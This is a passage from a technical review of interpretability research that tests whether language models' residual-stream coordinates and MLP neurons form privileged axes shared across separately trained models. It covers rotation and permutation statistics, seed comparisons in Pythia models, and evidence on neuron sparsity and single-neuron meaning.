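One of McCann's findings is hard to reconcile with random rotation. Autoencoders trained separately on each seed learned similar dictionaries at the middle layers, where nearly every direction had a close counterpart in the other seed's dictionary, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If one seed's activations were a random rotation of the other's, the directions that reconstruct them should be rotated too, and the best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine below 0.2. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random dictionary and moved little from it during training.

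#### What the rotation tests can detect

McCann used three tests to decide whether the fitted rotation $R$ was random. The simplest is its distance from the identity matrix, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. For an orthogonal matrix of size $d$,

$$\lVert R - I \rVert^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R).$$

A random rotation has a trace near zero, which gives a distance of $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. McCann measured 31.99. But the trace compares coordinates with the same index, and nothing in training ties coordinate 5 of one seed to coordinate 5 of another. If the two models had exactly the same axes in a different order, $R$ would be a permutation. A random permutation leaves one coordinate in place on average, so the distance would be about 31.97. The test therefore cannot distinguish models with identical but reordered axes from models with unrelated axes.

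The eigenvalue test has the same weakness. The eigenvalues of a rotation lie on the unit circle, and McCann found that their angles were distributed like those of random rotations, with a $p$-value of about 1.000. But a reordering that moves $\ell$ coordinates in a cycle has $\ell$ evenly spaced eigenvalues. A random reordering of 512 coordinates consists of about seven cycles on average, so its eigenvalues depart from an even spread by only about 1%. With 512 values, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that McCann used can detect only gaps of about 6% or more.

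The spectrum does not depend on the axes, so refining the statistics would not help. If we rotate both models by the same $Q$, the map between them becomes $Q^{\top}RQ$, which has the same eigenvalues as $R$. The spectrum is therefore the same whether the two models share their original coordinates or some arbitrary rotation of them.

The third test does depend on the axes. It measures the distance from $R$ to the nearest permutation matrix $P$, and McCann found an average of 29.6. The same formula, with $\mathrm{tr}(P^{\top}R)$ in place of $\mathrm{tr}(R)$, gives an average of 0.144 for the 512 entries of $R$ where $P$ has a 1. McCann attributes this fit to the search, since the best of many permutations fits even a random matrix to some extent.

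That explanation seems slightly incomplete. The entries of a random rotation of this size have a standard deviation of 0.044, and the largest of the 512 in a row averages about 0.135. A permutation can at best select the largest entry in every row, so random rotations should lie at least 29.8 from the nearest permutation. The fitted rotations are a little closer, and five or six perfectly matched coordinates would produce roughly that difference.

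| Measure, with 512 coordinates | Random rotation | Random reordering | McCann's fitted rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the identity | 32.0 | 31.97 | 31.99 |
| Spread of eigenvalue angles | nearly even | nearly even | nearly even |
| Distance from the nearest permutation | at least 29.8 | 0 | 29.6 |

This is only a hint, because if the search could also reverse signs, the limit for random rotations would drop to about 29.6 and the discrepancy would disappear. Running the same search on simulated random rotations would settle the question and take little compute. The table does rule out strong axis convergence, since a permutation that matched most coordinates would have been much closer.

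#### A small advantage for the original axes

De Varda and colleagues tested directly for weak alignment, with a rotation control. Besides the pairs from different families, which gave the averages of 0.27 and 0.25 reported earlier, they compared two Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds. These matched better in their original axes, at 0.30, but rotation reduced the match by about as much as it did for the other pairs. Sharing an architecture therefore improved the match without making it noticeably more dependent on the original axes.

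They also followed pairs of Pythia models through training at five sizes, including the 70-million-parameter size McCann studied. The average advantage of the original axes was 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 at the end. It increased at every size, mostly after the first 30,000 of 143,000 steps. An advantage this small is consistent with everything McCann measured. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the rotation is uniformly random, though that is a good approximation for transferring a dictionary.

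The original axes also did better than rotated ones when de Varda and colleagues matched language-model coordinates to brain scans of people reading sentences. A random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The correlations are weak, partly because the scans are noisy, but they dropped for all 12 models in both experiments. Three of the 12 were Mamba models, which do not use attention, so the drop does not depend on attention.

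The best rotation's large advantage on the linguistic features is not very surprising, because the tasks had only 23 quantities to predict between them and the streams have hundreds of coordinates. If a model represents each quantity along some direction, a rotation can map those directions onto axes, much as 23 separate linear classifiers could pick them out. Indeed, one rotation shared across the tasks scored as well as rotations fitted to each task. The comparison between models is a more demanding test of how canonical the axes are, because a single rotation has to fit hundreds of coordinates at once. The original axes fell well short of the best rotation there too.

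De Varda and colleagues suggest how the residual stream might acquire shared axes even though it has no activation function of its own. Adam could lead a residual coordinate to receive most of its input from a few MLP neurons. If those neurons converge between models, the coordinate would partly converge too. Repeating the comparison on pairs of models trained with SGD would test this. By the symmetry argument, the original axes should have no advantage under SGD with a single gain in each normalization, however similar the MLP neurons are.

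### The case for studying MLP neurons directly

Several interpretability researchers argued in 2026 that MLP neurons are good units of study in their own right. The architecture already privileges the neuron axes, so the new evidence concerns the other senses of "privileged."

Some of the evidence is statistical. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which activates only some of its MLP neurons for each token. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

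That points to special axes because, after a random rotation, the coordinates of an activation vector would be roughly normally distributed. The largest 7.8% of them would then hold only about 38% of the vector's squared length, and deleting the rest would probably do much more damage. Sparsity varies by model. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, inneratom-ai found that the share of neurons the Gemma 3 models had to keep ranged from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest.

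Other evidence concerns what single neurons represent. Cammarata's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B is that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, and counting the two signs separately suits a SwiGLU model because they can have quite different effects. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

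Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by what they add to the output instead of by what activates them. The Llama neuron mentioned above responds both to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that selected neurons usually detect harmful text better than keyword search, though less well than trained classifiers, and steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. These results support the claim that single neuron axes carry usable content.

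Shone and Dunlap also report that neurons write in an "approximately fixed basis across layers". They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning mostly stayed the same. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector, its column $w$ of the down projection, to the residual stream. If we rotate the whole model, every $w$ becomes $Rw$, all later layers read in the rotated coordinates, and the experiment has exactly the same result. The result therefore shows that layers share a coordinate system, which they do because they share a stream, but it isn't evidence that the residual coordinates are privileged.

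Guda uses "privileged" in another sense, to describe how the residual stream's directions are arranged around the direction that the model's output matrix assigns to the predicted token. That direction would rotate with the model too, so this arrangement is also a property of the geometry, not of the neuron axes or the residual coordinates.

None of these findings about MLP neurons establishes axis convergence, which requires comparing separately trained models. Stitching could provide that comparison, but cutting the models at the neurons would require two stitches, one for the neurons and one for the residual stream, which bypasses them. The stream stitch could be affine, since it only has to reconcile coordinates that the architecture leaves arbitrary. An affine neuron stitch would be useless, because the down projection usually has fewer outputs than there are neurons, so the stitch could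 generally turn the projection into any other linear map. The neuron stitch would have to be limited to reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive or negative factor, since only these maps amount to relabeling the neurons in a SwiGLU block.
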